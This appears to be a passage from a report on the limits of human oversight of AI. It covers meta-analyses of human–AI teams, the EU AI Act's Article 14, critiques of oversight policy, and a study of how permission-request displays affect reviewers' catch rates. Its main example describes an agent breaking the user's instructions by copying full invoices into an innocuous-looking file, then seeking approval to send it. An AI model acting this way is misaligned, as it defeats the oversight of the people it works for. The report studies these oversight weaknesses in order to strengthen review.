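A reviewer can catch errors and still make the final results worse by overruling the AI when it is right. The most extensive evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion.

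The effect sizes here are Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but somewhat worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, an organisation that cared only about the measured score would have done better to leave the whole task to whichever of the two was better at it.

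The average combines two opposite results. When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made performance worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the studies illustrates this with an AI that was right 73% of the time on two different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
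|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews have no basis for overruling it, so they reject good advice about as readily as bad. The AI's explanations and stated confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

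Most of the AI in these experiments was much weaker than today's. As AI becomes better than people at more tasks, cases like the hotel reviews will become more common, and giving a person the last word will more often reduce average accuracy. This is a serious objection to using human review to improve routine decisions.

The experiments mostly scored average accuracy or quality, in which one mistake counts for little, so they are a weaker objection to using human review to prevent disasters. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a few good suggestions but stops an agent from deleting a company's customer records may be well worth having. However, the 13.6% catch rate for dangerous commands suggests that reviewers may often fail to stop such actions.

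People and AI work better together when each judges independently. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models tend to make different mistakes. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it and lose some of this benefit. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's.

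### What European law will ask of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for ranking job applicants and assessing people's credit. Article 14 obliges the companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this task must be in a position to:

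- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for signs of malfunction;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The law sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control. Confirming matches separately may matter, since people working in pairs in the flight simulator were not significantly better at catching the aid's mistakes than people working alone.

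None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. The delay was partly meant to ensure that technical standards and guidelines are ready before companies must comply.

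Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists what people overseeing high-risk AI systems must be able to do. The list matches the known problems fairly well and names automation bias. But the article doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch, and in the flight simulator, warning people about automation bias only partly prevented it. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European intelligence agency's own translation and alert software would fall outside it.

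### Weak safeguard or real protection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. He argued that requiring it can then do harm, because it gives a false sense of security, makes flawed software easier to justify, and shifts blame from agencies and vendors to the person assigned to oversee the software.

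Human review can do harm by giving false assurance. Suppose a hospital would refuse to use a system that gets 5% of its outputs wrong, but the vendor promises that staff will review everything. The managers assume that reviewers catch 95% of errors, which would leave 0.25% of outputs wrong, so they buy the system. If the staff actually catch 44%, then 2.8% of outputs are wrong, about 11 times what the managers expected. The review removes errors, but the hospital would not have bought the system without it.

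Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who let AI do a task gradually lose the skill they need to check it. The evidence they cite on AI agents is early and comes partly from users' own reports. Two of the intelligence professionals interviewed about trust had noticed this loss of skill in colleagues, but nobody seems to have followed a group of reviewers for years and measured the share of errors they catch.

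The case for human review rests on evidence that the design of the review makes a large difference. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless unless the user knows what the agent did earlier. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoices into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a request that shows only the next step gives the user no reason to refuse.

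Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. They saw one of four displays: a short description of the next action, that description plus the action's exact details, a full log with the user's original instructions, or a single statement that combined the same facts to explain what the action would do. In the invoice example, the statement was that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The last column shows the result of the residual error formula for a system in which 5% of requests are unsafe.

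| Display | Unsafe requests caught | Safe requests refused | Median time | Approved requests that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds | 3.1% |
| Exact details | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds | 2.5% |
| Full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds | 1.9% |
| Statement of consequences | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds | 1.5% |

Approved requests were half as likely to be unsafe with the best display as with the short description. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The statement of consequences did better than the full log, but the difference could be due to chance, as the 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The analysis was exploratory. Every display that helped people catch more unsafe requests also led them to refuse slightly more safe ones.

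Even with the short description, the volunteers' catch rate was 45%, compared with 13.6% for the permission requests in Anthropic's test. The most likely reason is that half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, and they knew that judging them was the whole task. They also made only 12 decisions, whereas some of Anthropic's testers had seen more than 50 requests. The rates in the table are therefore probably much higher than they would be in daily work, where unsafe requests are rare, though a better display may still help there.

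The display also needs software that can work out the consequences. In a separate test, the monitoring program detected 89% of 120 violations. If it fails to detect where a file came from, it will show the user a falsely reassuring statement. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the statement or the log.

Green's criticism applies best to rules that require a human reviewer and assume the reviewer will catch errors. The results for permission requests late in a long session support his criticism. The evidence that review protects against errors comes mainly from people who know the subject, have a source to check against and face reasonably common errors, like the doctors correcting their notes. A better display can provide the source, but it can't give reviewers knowledge of the subject or make rare errors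 more common.

Some measures reduce the number of machine errors that people have to catch. For example, an agent without access to the customer database cannot delete it, even if the user is too tired to notice a mistake. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use computers. The choice of method had more effect on how often people were exposed to problematic actions than on how well they corrected them.

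For the actions that remain, Green would require evidence that the proposed oversight works before an agency adopts a system. An organisation can get some of this evidence by planting known errors in the output, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend as a continuing check on reviewers. It needs to plant a fair number to measure the catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. If a team together catches 120 of 200, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%. The planted errors should be as rare and as convincing as the real ones, and the organisation should replace them when it updates the model.
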